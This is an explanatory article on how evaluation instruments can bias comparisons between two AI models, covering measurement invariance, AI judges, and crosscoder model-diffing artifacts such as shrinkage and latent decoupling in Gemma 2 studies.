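# Measurement asymmetries when one instrument is used to compare two AI models

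## What a comparison with one instrument assumes

People usually compare two AI models by giving them the same test. The models might be rival products, an old version and its replacement, or one model before and after a round of training. An *instrument* is whatever produces the measurement, such as a set of exam questions, a second AI model that grades answers, or a program that reads the numbers inside the network. A *measurement asymmetry* exists when the instrument's error differs between the two models, or between what they share and what only one of them has. The measured difference then partly reflects the instrument as well as the models.

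Giving both models the same questions, under the same conditions and with the same grader, looks fair and has advantages. If the models took different exams, one might score higher only because its questions were easier, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. A common exam removes that possibility. The same questions also tend to be hard for different models, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes much of the variation between questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this as a "free" gain in precision. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models that solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant if their scores are treated as separate samples. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the threshold to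 about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Giving two models the same exam means they have the same luck with the questions, but it does not guarantee that the exam measures both equally well. Comparisons assume that it does, and Li (2026) notes in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that people rarely state this assumption. Li studies AI graders that compare successive versions of a software agent, where the reasoning is that if the grader stays fixed, a difference in graded success reflects a difference in actual success. Comparisons that use benchmarks or tools that look inside a network depend on the same inference.

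### The difference between two scores

Write each model's score *S* as its true value *T* plus the instrument's error *e*:

S_A = T_A + e_A  
S_B = T_B + e_B

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

S_B − S_A = (T_B − T_A) + (e_B − e_A)

The reported difference between two models is the true difference plus the difference between the instrument's errors on each. The comparison is accurate if those errors are equal, even when they are large. Equal errors of twenty points cancel, but errors of one point and four points shift the result by three points, which can reverse the ranking of two models whose true scores are two points apart.

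*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) derives the same identity for a study that compares prompts instead of models. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that asserted invented facts. In a balanced audit of 288 answers, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 (a summary of how many flags are right and how many real cases are caught, where 1 is perfect). But on 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed 9.3 points more invented claims after a follow-up prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. The reference grader's labels showed a rise of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The other 7 points are the difference between the scorer's errors under the two prompts. The reference grader was itself a language model, so 2.3 is also an estimate,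 though a second grader from another company gave the same figure. The scorer's false-alarm rate also ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, but with 48 answers per prompt that variation was not statistically significant.

JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of metrology, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. A language model's score has random error because the model often answers the same question differently each time, and because a different but equally good set of questions would have produced a slightly different score. Using four times as many independent questions halves this error. Rerunning the same questions reduces only the error from variation in the answers, not the error from the choice of questions.

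A bias that is the same for both models cancels. A luggage scale that reads one kilogram heavy still gives the right difference between two suitcases; a scale that reads heavy only for suitcases with wheels does not. But "the same" has to mean the same number of points, and equal error *rates* do not ensure that. Take a grader that marks answers right or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it grades correct, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it grades wrong. The graded success rate, in the formula that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses, is

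accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

If the grader has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for both models, and A answers 50% of the questions correctly and B 60%, their measured scores are 55% and 62%, so B's ten-point lead shrinks to seven. Li proves that when the error rates are equal for both models and the grader is better than chance, the difference keeps its sign and is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. If the specificity is only 60% on A's answers, perhaps because A's mistakes are more persuasive, A's measured score rises to 65% while B's stays at 62%, and A ranks above B even though B answers more questions correctly.

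When an instrument favors one model, collecting more data leaves the bias in place and makes the resulting gap look more certain. Suppose two models should both score 70%, but the instrument adds three points to one of them. With 400 questions each, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points if one treats the scores as separate samples, so a careful analyst would call the gap noise. With 10,000 questions each, the margin is about 1.3 points, and the same analyst would conclude that one model is better. Large surveys can have the same problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined a survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated first-dose Covid vaccination among American adults by 17 points. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of around 0.2 points.

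Language models provide similar cases. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested fifteen models on 2,365 school science questions, each in sixteen versions that varied the wording of the instructions and the order of the options. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, averaged 88.5% with no solved examples in the prompt and 67.7% with two solved examples before every question. It scored 3.8 points above another small model, Qwen2-1.5B, without the examples and 16.6 points below it with them. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns of a chat, most or all of the loss disappeared, but the same change barely affected the score of a third model, Falcon3-3B. Whether 67.7% counts as an error depends on what is being measured. Li and Ni treat performance in the two settings as separate quantities, each with its own winner. As a measure of the model's science knowledge,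 though, 67.7% is far too low, and averaging over more questions in the same format would not correct it, because the format shifts the results on every question.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists ran into this problem with people. A vocabulary test that favours one group of test-takers at equal vocabulary gives a wrong comparison between groups, however many people take it. The condition that rules this out is *measurement invariance*, and its standard reference is Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. The definition, which Meredith credits to Mellenbergh, is

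F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v

Here *x* is the observed score, *w* is the true level of the trait, and *v* is the group to which the test-taker belongs. The distribution function *F* gives the probability of a score of *x* or lower. As Wu, Li and Zumbo explain it, the probability of an observed score, given the true score and the group, equals its probability given the true score alone. When the test-takers are AI models, the group is the model, so two models that are equally good at chemistry must have the same chance of getting each possible score on the chemistry test.

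The definition allows the two models to score differently if their abilities differ. If B is better, an invariant test should give B the higher score. The definition rules out only differences in scores at equal ability, including differences in more than the average. Meredith defines a weaker version that requires only the averages and spread of scores to match. He includes the spread because, if a hiring test is noisier for one group, equally qualified applicants have different chances of getting the job. He also warns that a test that is invariant between men and women may not be invariant once each sex is divided by age. Likewise, evidence that a benchmark is invariant between two families of models does not show whether it is invariant between two versions within a family.

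One clear failure involves personality questionnaires. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave language models a standard questionnaire in which some statements describe a trait and others describe its opposite. The models often agreed with both. On a five-point scale, the average gap between the two kinds of item, after reversing the scores of the opposites, was close to zero in a sample of more than a million people. It was 0.6 for GPT-4, high for a human but within the human range, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. This problem also affects comparisons between models. If the gap comes from a uniform pull towards agreement, Llama 2 would score about 0.45 points higher than GPT-4 on a questionnaire made up only of statements like "I am extraverted", even if both had the same level of extraversion, supposing there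 is any such trait to measure.

In a later paper with an overlapping team, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the score on a question as

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the trait, α a constant shift, λ the strength with which the score responds to the trait, and ε noise. Invariance requires all of these to work the same way for both models. A difference in α gives one model a fixed bonus. A difference in λ is more awkward, because the resulting error changes with the level of the trait, and no single correction in points removes it. The paper argues that nobody can take invariance between language models for granted. Its example is MMLU, a widely used benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal questions raises a model's average there, and it would be absurd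 to conclude that the model's general intelligence had risen with it.

Biased scores can still put models in the right order, which is arguably all a leaderboard has to do. An unequal bias reverses an order only if it exceeds the true gap, and many gaps are wide. The same paper supports much of this. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, accuracy figures changed but the ranking of models held. However, the paper says rankings are stable only among models that share the same training data, which rival developers' models do not. The comparisons people argue about are also mostly close ones, where a smaller bias can reverse the order.

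Checking for invariance is hard because *w* can't be observed. A three-point gap could come from the models or from the instrument, and which one can't be determined from the overall scores alone. That takes other evidence, such as trusted labels for some of the answers, or individual questions that are easier for one model than for another of equal overall ability, a pattern psychologists call differential item functioning.

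### Instruments that read answers and instruments that read the network

The most familiar instruments are benchmarks, which have fixed questions and known answers. When there is no answer key, or answers run to several paragraphs, evaluators often use an *AI judge*, a language model that grades other models' answers. Fiedler distinguishes two common uses, grading each answer on its own against a rubric or key and picking the better of two models' answers. A judge's grades can reflect style and length as well as content, so its accuracy can easily depend on which model wrote the answers.

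A safety *audit* measures behaviour rather than ability. Testers place a model in scenarios where it could, for example, deceive a user or help with a crime, and count how often it does. In many audits, one AI system plays the user and another grades the transcript. The grader's errors therefore affect the results, as do flaws in the scenarios, which may look realistic to one model and staged to another.

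Other instruments read a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, instead of its answers. Each layer typically produces thousands of these numbers for every word or word fragment. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one property from them. For instance, researchers can collect a model's activations on true and false sentences and train a probe to tell the two apart. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns without researchers choosing a property in advance. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent* and ideally represents a single concept, such as French cities or sarcasm. A *crosscoder* is similar but learns one dictionary for two models at once.

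With such tools, using the same instrument on two models may not measure the same thing, because the tenth number in one model's activations need not represent what the tenth number represents in another's. Li and Ni trained an image classifier several times from different random starting points and measured how consistently a given position in the activations ranked images across runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the score was 0.003. It rose to 0.813 after they rotated the runs into a common set of coordinates, so most of the information was present in each run but in different coordinates. A probe carried unchanged from one run to another would have detected almost nothing, and a careless reader might have concluded that the second network lacked the property.

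### Asymmetry between models and asymmetry between kinds of content

That probe is an example of asymmetry between the models, because the instrument measures one more accurately than the other and e_B − e_A is not zero. A separate problem arises when the instrument treats the two models identically but is better at detecting *shared content*, the features, abilities or behaviours that both models have, than *distinctive content*, which only one of them has. This is to be expected because test makers test for what they have thought of, and they are unlikely to have thought of an ability that has so far appeared in only one model. The result can be a *missed distinctive*, where the instrument fails to detect something that only one model has or reports it as common to both. The opposite mistake is a *false distinctive*, where the instrument reports shared content as belonging to only one model.

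Suppose model B has 1,000 features, 950 that it shares with model A and 50 that only it has. The instrument finds 90% of the shared features and 40% of the distinctive ones. It correctly labels the distinctive features it finds, but it mislabels 2% of the shared features it finds as distinctive to B.

| | Shared with A | B's own | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features B has | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Features the instrument finds | 855 | 20 | 875 |
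| Features it reports as B's own | 17 | 20 | 37 |
| Features it does not find | 95 | 30 | 125 |

This instrument is excellent by the usual overall measures. It finds 87.5% of everything in B, and 98% of its labels are right. But the purpose of the comparison is to list what makes B different, and 17 of the 37 entries on that list are false. The list also misses 30 of the 50 real differences. False entries make up almost half the list because the 2% error rate applies to 855 features, while the instrument found only 20 real differences.

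The count is a poor guide to the quality of the list. The instrument's count of 37 is only 13 short of the true 50 because false entries partly make up for the missing ones. At a mislabelling rate of 3.5%, the instrument would report the correct number, 50, but 30 of those features would be false. The share of false entries also grows as the models become more alike, as when a model is compared with a slightly retrained copy of itself. If B had only 5 features of its own among the 1,000, the instrument would report about 20 at its original mislabelling rate, and 18 of those would be false.

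Confirming that the instrument is equally accurate on both models would not help either. If A also had 50 features of its own, with the same error rates, the instrument would report 37 distinctive features for each model. The difference of zero between the counts would be correct, but nearly half the entries on each list would be wrong.

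## A joint dictionary that reported false chat-only concepts in Gemma 2

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of concepts for two models, and researchers use it to list the concepts that only one of them has. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines such a list for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and reports that about two thirds of the entries were wrong. The crosscoder had attributed 3,176 latents, or dictionary entries, to the chat version alone, but 2,132 of them were also present in the base version, the model before Google trained it to hold conversations. The paper traces the errors to a penalty in the crosscoder's training. A different training rule removed nearly all of them.

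### One code, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in a research note from the AI company Anthropic. Researchers run the same text through both models and record each model's activations for every token (a word or word fragment). An encoder then combines the two sets of activations into a single code:

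f_j = max(0, u_j · h_base + v_j · h_chat + t_j)

Here h_base and h_chat are the two models' activations, u_j and v_j are the weights that latent *j* applies to them, and t_j is a constant. Both models share a single f_j, which is how strongly latent *j* is active on that token. It is zero for most latents on most tokens, so the code is sparse.

The models differ in the decoders, which rebuild each model's activations from the code. Leaving out a constant in each line,

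ĥ_base = Σ f_j b_j  
ĥ_chat = Σ f_j c_j

so every latent has two directions, b_j in the base model and c_j in the chat model. If latent 500 stands for French cities, a mention of Lyon makes f_500 positive, and the crosscoder adds a multiple of b_500 to its reconstruction of the base model and the same multiple of c_500 to its reconstruction of the chat model.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

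L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ Σ f_j (‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖)

The squared terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs each model. The last term is the L1 penalty, which multiplies each active latent's activation by the summed lengths of its two directions, adds up the results, and scales the total by μ, a coefficient the researchers choose. Without such a penalty, the crosscoder could use thousands of latents on every token, and there would be little reason to expect any one of them to represent a recognisable concept.

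Adding the two lengths was a deliberate choice. It pushes a direction to zero when that direction contributes little to the reconstruction, which is useful for finding latents that belong to one model. If ‖c_j‖ is 1 and ‖b_j‖ is 0.1, the sum is 1.1, and removing the base direction reduces it by 0.1. Penalizing the length of b_j and c_j joined into a single vector would have a much weaker effect, because that length is 1.005 and removing the base direction reduces it by only 0.005.

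To sort the latents, researchers compare the two lengths. Minder and colleagues write the relative decoder norm as

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖c_j‖ − ‖b_j‖) / max(‖c_j‖, ‖b_j‖))

A latent has Δ = 1 if it has no base direction, Δ = 0 if it has no chat direction, and Δ = 0.5 if its two directions are equally long. Lindsey and colleagues, who proposed the comparison, set no fixed boundaries for it. Minder and colleagues label latents base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. A chat-only latent's base direction is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and a shared latent's shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the other. These boundaries are a convention, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead fits boundaries separately to each trained crosscoder.

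In early work, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three obvious groups. Between four and five thousand latents seemed specific to each model, and nearly all the others were shared. The crosscoder seemed to have separated what further training had added from what it had removed. But the researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents, and they described the work as preliminary.

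### How the penalty can erase a real direction

If the base model lacks a concept, its direction for that concept should shrink to zero, because training penalizes any length and the direction brings no benefit. The method assumes the converse, that a missing direction means a missing concept, which does not follow. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this assumption fails.

One of them, *complete shrinkage*, can affect a concept that both models have but that is weaker in the base model. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the latent's activation is 1, and the penalty weight μ is 0.8. If the crosscoder gives the base direction its true length of 0.4, the base model's reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If it sets the length to zero, there is no penalty and the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, so leaving the concept out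 of the base model gives a lower loss. Intermediate lengths do not help either. For example, a length of 0.2 gives an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.16, for a total of 0.20.

The chat direction also shrinks, from 1 to 0.6, but stays above zero. The relative norm is then exactly 1, so the latent is classed as chat-only. With the true strengths, the relative norm would have been 0.8, which is outside the chat-only range. The base model's 0.4 is now in the reconstruction error, the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder fails to rebuild.

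### How one concept can become two latents

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with other latents. Imagine that both models represent French cities with a direction of length 1. The concept is active in both models on 100 tokens, in the chat model alone on another 20, and in the base model alone on another 10. An informative dictionary would have three latents: a shared one for the 100 tokens, a chat-only one for the 20, and a base-only one for the 10. Without the coefficient μ, its L1 penalty would be 100 × (1 + 1) + 20 + 10 = 230.

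The crosscoder can get the same reconstruction from two latents. One has only a chat direction and is active on 120 tokens, and the other has only a base direction and is active on 110. The penalty is still 120 + 110 = 230, but this solution takes one fewer dictionary entry, which the crosscoder can use for something else. The first latent is then classed as "chat-only", even though the base model also uses its concept on 100 of the same 120 tokens.

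Minder and colleagues found traces of this in the Gemma crosscoder. They compared the chat directions of its chat-only latents with the base directions of its base-only latents and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. For each pair, the dictionary listed nearly the same direction twice, once as chat-only and once as base-only.

### Latent scaling

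To find out which entries were false, Minder and colleagues went back to the activations themselves. Their method, *latent scaling*, takes a supposedly chat-only latent and measures how much of its chat direction is present in the base model when the latent is active. For a latent with activation f_i on token *i* and chat direction c, it finds the multiple β that best fits a set of target vectors y_i, by minimising

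Σ ‖β f_i c − y_i‖²

Multiplying out the square gives

β² ‖c‖² Σ f_i² − 2β Σ f_i (c · y_i) + Σ ‖y_i‖²

and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ f_i (c · y_i) / (‖c‖² Σ f_i²)

The numerator is large if the targets point along c when the latent is active. In the simplest case, the latent is either on or off, and the concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength. β is then that strength multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present.

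The calculation of β_base uses the base model's activations as targets, and the calculation of β_chat uses the chat model's. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. Even for a chat-only concept, ν will rarely be exactly 0, because models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap.

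A high ratio shows that an entry is suspect but not what went wrong. For that, Minder and colleagues apply the same formula to two parts of the activations. The *error ratio* uses what remains of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. If shrinkage has deleted a base direction, the concept is still in that remainder. The *reconstruction ratio* uses the crosscoder's reconstructions, where the concept will turn up if other latents are carrying it. For the examples above, ignoring shrinkage in the French-cities case, the values are:

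| | Relative norm | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept in the chat model only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak base concept erased by the penalty | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| French cities split into two latents | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Concept equally strong in both, one latent | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The relative norm is the same in the first three rows, although only the first describes a real difference in what the models represent.

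Latent scaling can also wrongly label a concept as chat-only. It looks for the *chat* model's direction in the base model, so if the base model represents the same concept in another direction, the ratio will be low and the entry will wrongly pass. This is probably a modest problem for a model and its own fine-tuned version, since 90% of shared latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma had base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For two models trained separately, the formula would mean little in this form, because their activations need not use the same coordinates.

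### The Gemma 2 comparison

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on activations from layer 13 of 26 in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents and learned from the same mixture of web pages and chat transcripts. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used *BatchTopK*, which limits how many latents can be active instead of penalizing their size. For a batch of *n* tokens, BatchTopK multiplies each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its directions, keeps the *n* × *k* largest results and sets the rest to zero. The researchers set *k* to 100, so an average of 100 latents were active per token, and tuned the L1 crosscoder to about the same number.

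BatchTopK should help with both faults. It does not penalize a direction once its latent is among those kept, so deleting a weak base direction that improves the reconstruction would not lower the loss. Splitting a concept also uses up more of the limited number of activations that BatchTopK keeps. In the French-cities example, the three-latent version uses 130 activations, one on each of 130 tokens. The two-latent version uses 230, because both latents are active on the 100 tokens that the models have in common.

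For the same pair of models, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents labelled chat-only and 1,437 labelled base-only, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. Minder and colleagues count a latent as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6. By that standard, 67% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were false, compared with one of BatchTopK's 134. Their stricter test for a truly *chat-specific* latent requires an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents pass this test, but most of the L1 crosscoder's fail.

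BatchTopK's list of 134 latents might have fewer mistakes simply because it is shorter, so the researchers also compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norms, most of them well below the 0.9 cut-off. BatchTopK had more latents with low ratios at every threshold they tried. For example, 301 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1, and 979 had ratios below 0.4, compared with 201. The L1 crosscoder had therefore both added false differences and found fewer of the real ones.

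The same pattern appeared in four other pairs of models:

| Models compared | L1: reported as new | L1: false | BatchTopK: reported as new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
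| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model before and after more training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The false share is highest in the last two rows, where the models are most alike and real differences are scarcest. BatchTopK had no false entries in these rows because its lists were empty, so the zeros are weaker evidence in its favour than they appear. In the medical comparison, it found 55 candidate latents with ratios below 0.4, but none reached a relative norm of 0.9. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, report that directions of exactly zero length practically never occur in standard crosscoders trained with BatchTopK. Researchers have to take the most extreme latents and choose a cutoff themselves.

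Another team's crosscoder had the same faults. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, had trained a smaller L1 crosscoder on the same two Gemma models. Its latents fell into the same three groups, with about 225 chat-specific and about 60 base-specific, and they wondered whether the imbalance was a fact about Gemma or a product of their set-up. Minder and colleagues examined that crosscoder and found that many of its chat-only latents showed shrinkage or decoupling, with even higher error ratios than in their own crosscoder.

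Part of the imbalance may come from the scale of the activations. Minder and colleagues observe that the chat model's activations are larger, which shifts the relative norms towards the chat model. If many shared concepts are a little weaker in the base model for that reason, an L1 penalty that weights both models equally will erase base directions more often than chat directions.

### Do the latents account for chat behaviour?

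Latent scaling and the crosscoder both work with activations, so agreement between them does not show that a latent affects what the model writes. Minder and colleagues tested for this effect by patching, or replacing activations partway through a computation. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat directions of a chosen set of latents, with each direction multiplied by its latent's activation, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the chosen latents account for the difference between the models, the output should move towards the unpatched chat model's output.

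The measure of distance was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the KL divergence compares two such sets of probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the patched model's probability for token *t* and q(t) is the chat model's. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. If the chat model gives "I" a 90% chance of coming next and "Sure" 10%, and the patched model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.51. If the patched model instead gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04.

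The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. The researchers measured divergence over each whole answer and separately over its second to tenth tokens, where the base and chat models differ most. They ranked the 3,176 latents described above from each crosscoder by relative norm, then patched in the top or bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the divergence on the early tokens by 50% compared with unmodified base activations, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%, so a high relative norm in that crosscoder did identify latents that mattered to the chat model's behaviour.

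In the L1 crosscoder, the top half of the latents by relative norm did about as well as the bottom half, or worse. When the same latents were ranked by latent scaling, the top half did better than the bottom half, and on the early tokens it came close to matching BatchTopK's best half. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned many useful chat latents, but the relative norm did not identify them. For example, one latent that is active when the chat model has to reinterpret or clarify a request ranked 3,143rd of 3,176 by relative norm, but was among the 160 most chat-specific on each of the two scaling ratios.

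The comparison is somewhat unfair to L1. All 3,176 of its latents had relative norms between 0.9 and 1, while the BatchTopK latents covered a much wider range, and a ranking is less informative when the values are so similar. The narrow range cannot be the whole explanation, though, because latent scaling found large differences among the same L1 latents.

The genuine chat-only latents were also easier for people to interpret. BatchTopK's chat-only latents include one that responds to requests for harmful instructions, one that responds to false statements by the user, and one that responds to questions about the model's own experiences. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were the hardest to interpret. This may help explain why Lindsey and colleagues could make little sense of most of the model-specific latents in Claude, although nobody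 can infer from the Gemma results how many of those were false.

### What the corrected dictionary leaves out

Minder and colleagues studied small models, mostly at a middle layer, and concentrated on chat-only latents. They make no firm claims about larger models or other layers. A more serious limit is that both crosscoders missed much of the difference between the models. When the researchers patched in everything the dictionary captured, the divergence fell by 78% on the early tokens but by only 59% over full answers. They then kept the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model and added only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. This leftover part did much worse than the dictionary on the early tokens but slightly better over full answers. The dictionary therefore describes the start of the chat model's replies fairly well but the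 rest poorly.

The input text also matters. About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are active mainly on template tokens, which mark where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Kissane and colleagues had left out Gemma's official template because it often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could explain why Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder found so few chat-only latents.

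BatchTopK has since become a common choice. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Delta-Crosscoder* because of the faults in L1 training. But in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken still found "mirror features", which are latents assigned to one model that closely resemble those assigned to the other.

Crosscoders also cannot distinguish a concept that a model learned during chat training from an old concept that it now uses in new places. Each latent has one activation f_j for both models, which does not record which model made the latent active. In 60% of the 109 matching pairs in the L1 crosscoder, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. The models apparently had the same concept but used it on different occasions, so the difference in use is real but the label "chat-only" is wrong.

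Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, have since found a way to measure such changes in use. They studied a small reasoning model, the student, before and after a form of training in which it writes answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Their BatchTopK crosscoder had one input for each version of the student and one for the teacher. Encoding each student version through its own input alone was unreliable because the two versions' activations differed by only 7 to 12% of their size. As a result, training the crosscoder determined the sum of the encoder weights for the two student inputs but left their difference close to its random starting value.

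Yu and colleagues' solution, the *swap readout*, puts the same student version into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's activations fixed, so the arbitrary difference between the weights cancels. Running it once with the student from before training and once with the student from after training shows which latents start or stop being active on the same text. In all three experiments, the activation frequency of more than 98% of the frequently used latents changed by less than 20%. Some changed more. With one teacher, a latent that responds to the word "Wait" became active 35% less often after training, which brought it close to the teacher's own rate. Yu and colleagues conclude that the student gained no new concepts but learned to make different use of the ones it already shared with its teacher. Their evidence for the change in use is stronger than their evidence that nothing new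 appeared, because a crosscoder is inherently biased toward shared latents.

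## Joint dictionaries that miss what only one model has

The BatchTopK crosscoder's list of 134 chat-only latents in Gemma 2 contained almost no false entries, but such a list can still omit most of the concepts that only the chat model has. Joint dictionaries tend to miss these concepts because a shared latent lowers the reconstruction error in two models, while an exclusive latent lowers it in only one. When a dictionary has too few entries for everything the models represent, training fills it mainly with shared content. Some concepts that only one model has are then left out, and others end up in a latent with several meanings. Researchers have proposed several remedies, and the most closely studied one finds more of the real differences but also reports more false ones.

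### Why training favours shared latents

Suppose a concept has strength *s* in a model and is active on a share *p* of tokens. A latent that represents it removes about s² of squared error on each of those tokens and adds about μs in penalty, where μ is the weight of the L1 penalty. Averaged over all tokens, the loss falls by

p(s² − μs) for a latent that serves one model  
2p(s² − μs) for a latent that serves both

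Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty and brings twice the benefit of a latent exclusive to one model, so its net gain is twice as large. Yet it uses only one dictionary entry. This doesn't disadvantage exclusive concepts if the dictionary has room for every concept worth representing, because any latent with a positive gain lowers the loss. If space is short, keeping the latents with the largest gains gives the lowest loss, so an exclusive concept must be active twice as often as an equally strong shared one to get an entry.

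For example, if the dictionary has room for shared concepts that are active on at least 1 token in 10,000, exclusive concepts must be active on at least 2 in 10,000 to be included. Suppose the frequency of a concept is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words. Doubling the threshold then halves the number of concepts above it, so the dictionary finds half as large a share of the exclusive concepts as of the shared ones. The exclusive concepts it misses are the rarer ones, which is a problem for anyone looking for a behaviour that a model shows only on unusual requests.

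Two rare concepts can sometimes enter the dictionary by sharing a latent. For example, if two exclusive concepts are each active on 1.5 tokens in 10,000, neither reaches the threshold alone. A latent that points halfway between their directions is active on 3 tokens in 10,000, but it captures only (1 + c)/2 of each concept's squared strength, where *c* is the cosine similarity of the two directions. Ignoring the penalty, this latent is worth as much as a single concept active on 1.5 × (1 + c) tokens in 10,000, which reaches the threshold if *c* is at least one third. On inspection, the latent will appear to have two meanings. Exclusive latents can therefore be active unusually often either because only common concepts entered the dictionary or because several concepts share a latent, and only sharing makes them hard to interpret.

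BatchTopK does not remove this preference and may even strengthen it. Its limit counts a shared latent's activation once, although that activation improves two reconstructions, so a doubled penalty no longer offsets the doubled benefit. Its ranking also uses the summed lengths of each latent's directions, so at equal activation, a shared latent with two directions of length 1 ranks above an exclusive latent with one direction of length 1.

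### Toy models with known answers

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, both similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. To test whether a shortage of space could cause this, the researchers generated artificial activations for two imaginary models from features they had chosen.

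With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, the exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were active more often, as the argument predicts. But the number of features changed along with the dictionary size, and 1,024 latents could still in principle give each of the 700 features its own. The crosscoder may have used several latents for some features, which would have left less room than the totals suggest. Dictionaries for real models probably have much less room, since the researchers say that even their largest sparse autoencoders fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

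Jiralerspong and Bricken later found related evidence in their own toy model. They trained three kinds of joint dictionary, all with BatchTopK, and every kind learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones. This happened even when the dictionary had as many latents as there were concepts.

In the Claude comparisons, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also consistently found almost the same number of exclusive latents in both models. The latents they could interpret were similar too, with chatbot behaviour on both lists. A shortage of space does not explain this pattern. The counts followed the true proportions in their toy model, and Kissane and colleagues got uneven counts when they replicated the work on Gemma. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspect that something particular to their own models or training set-up causes the pattern.

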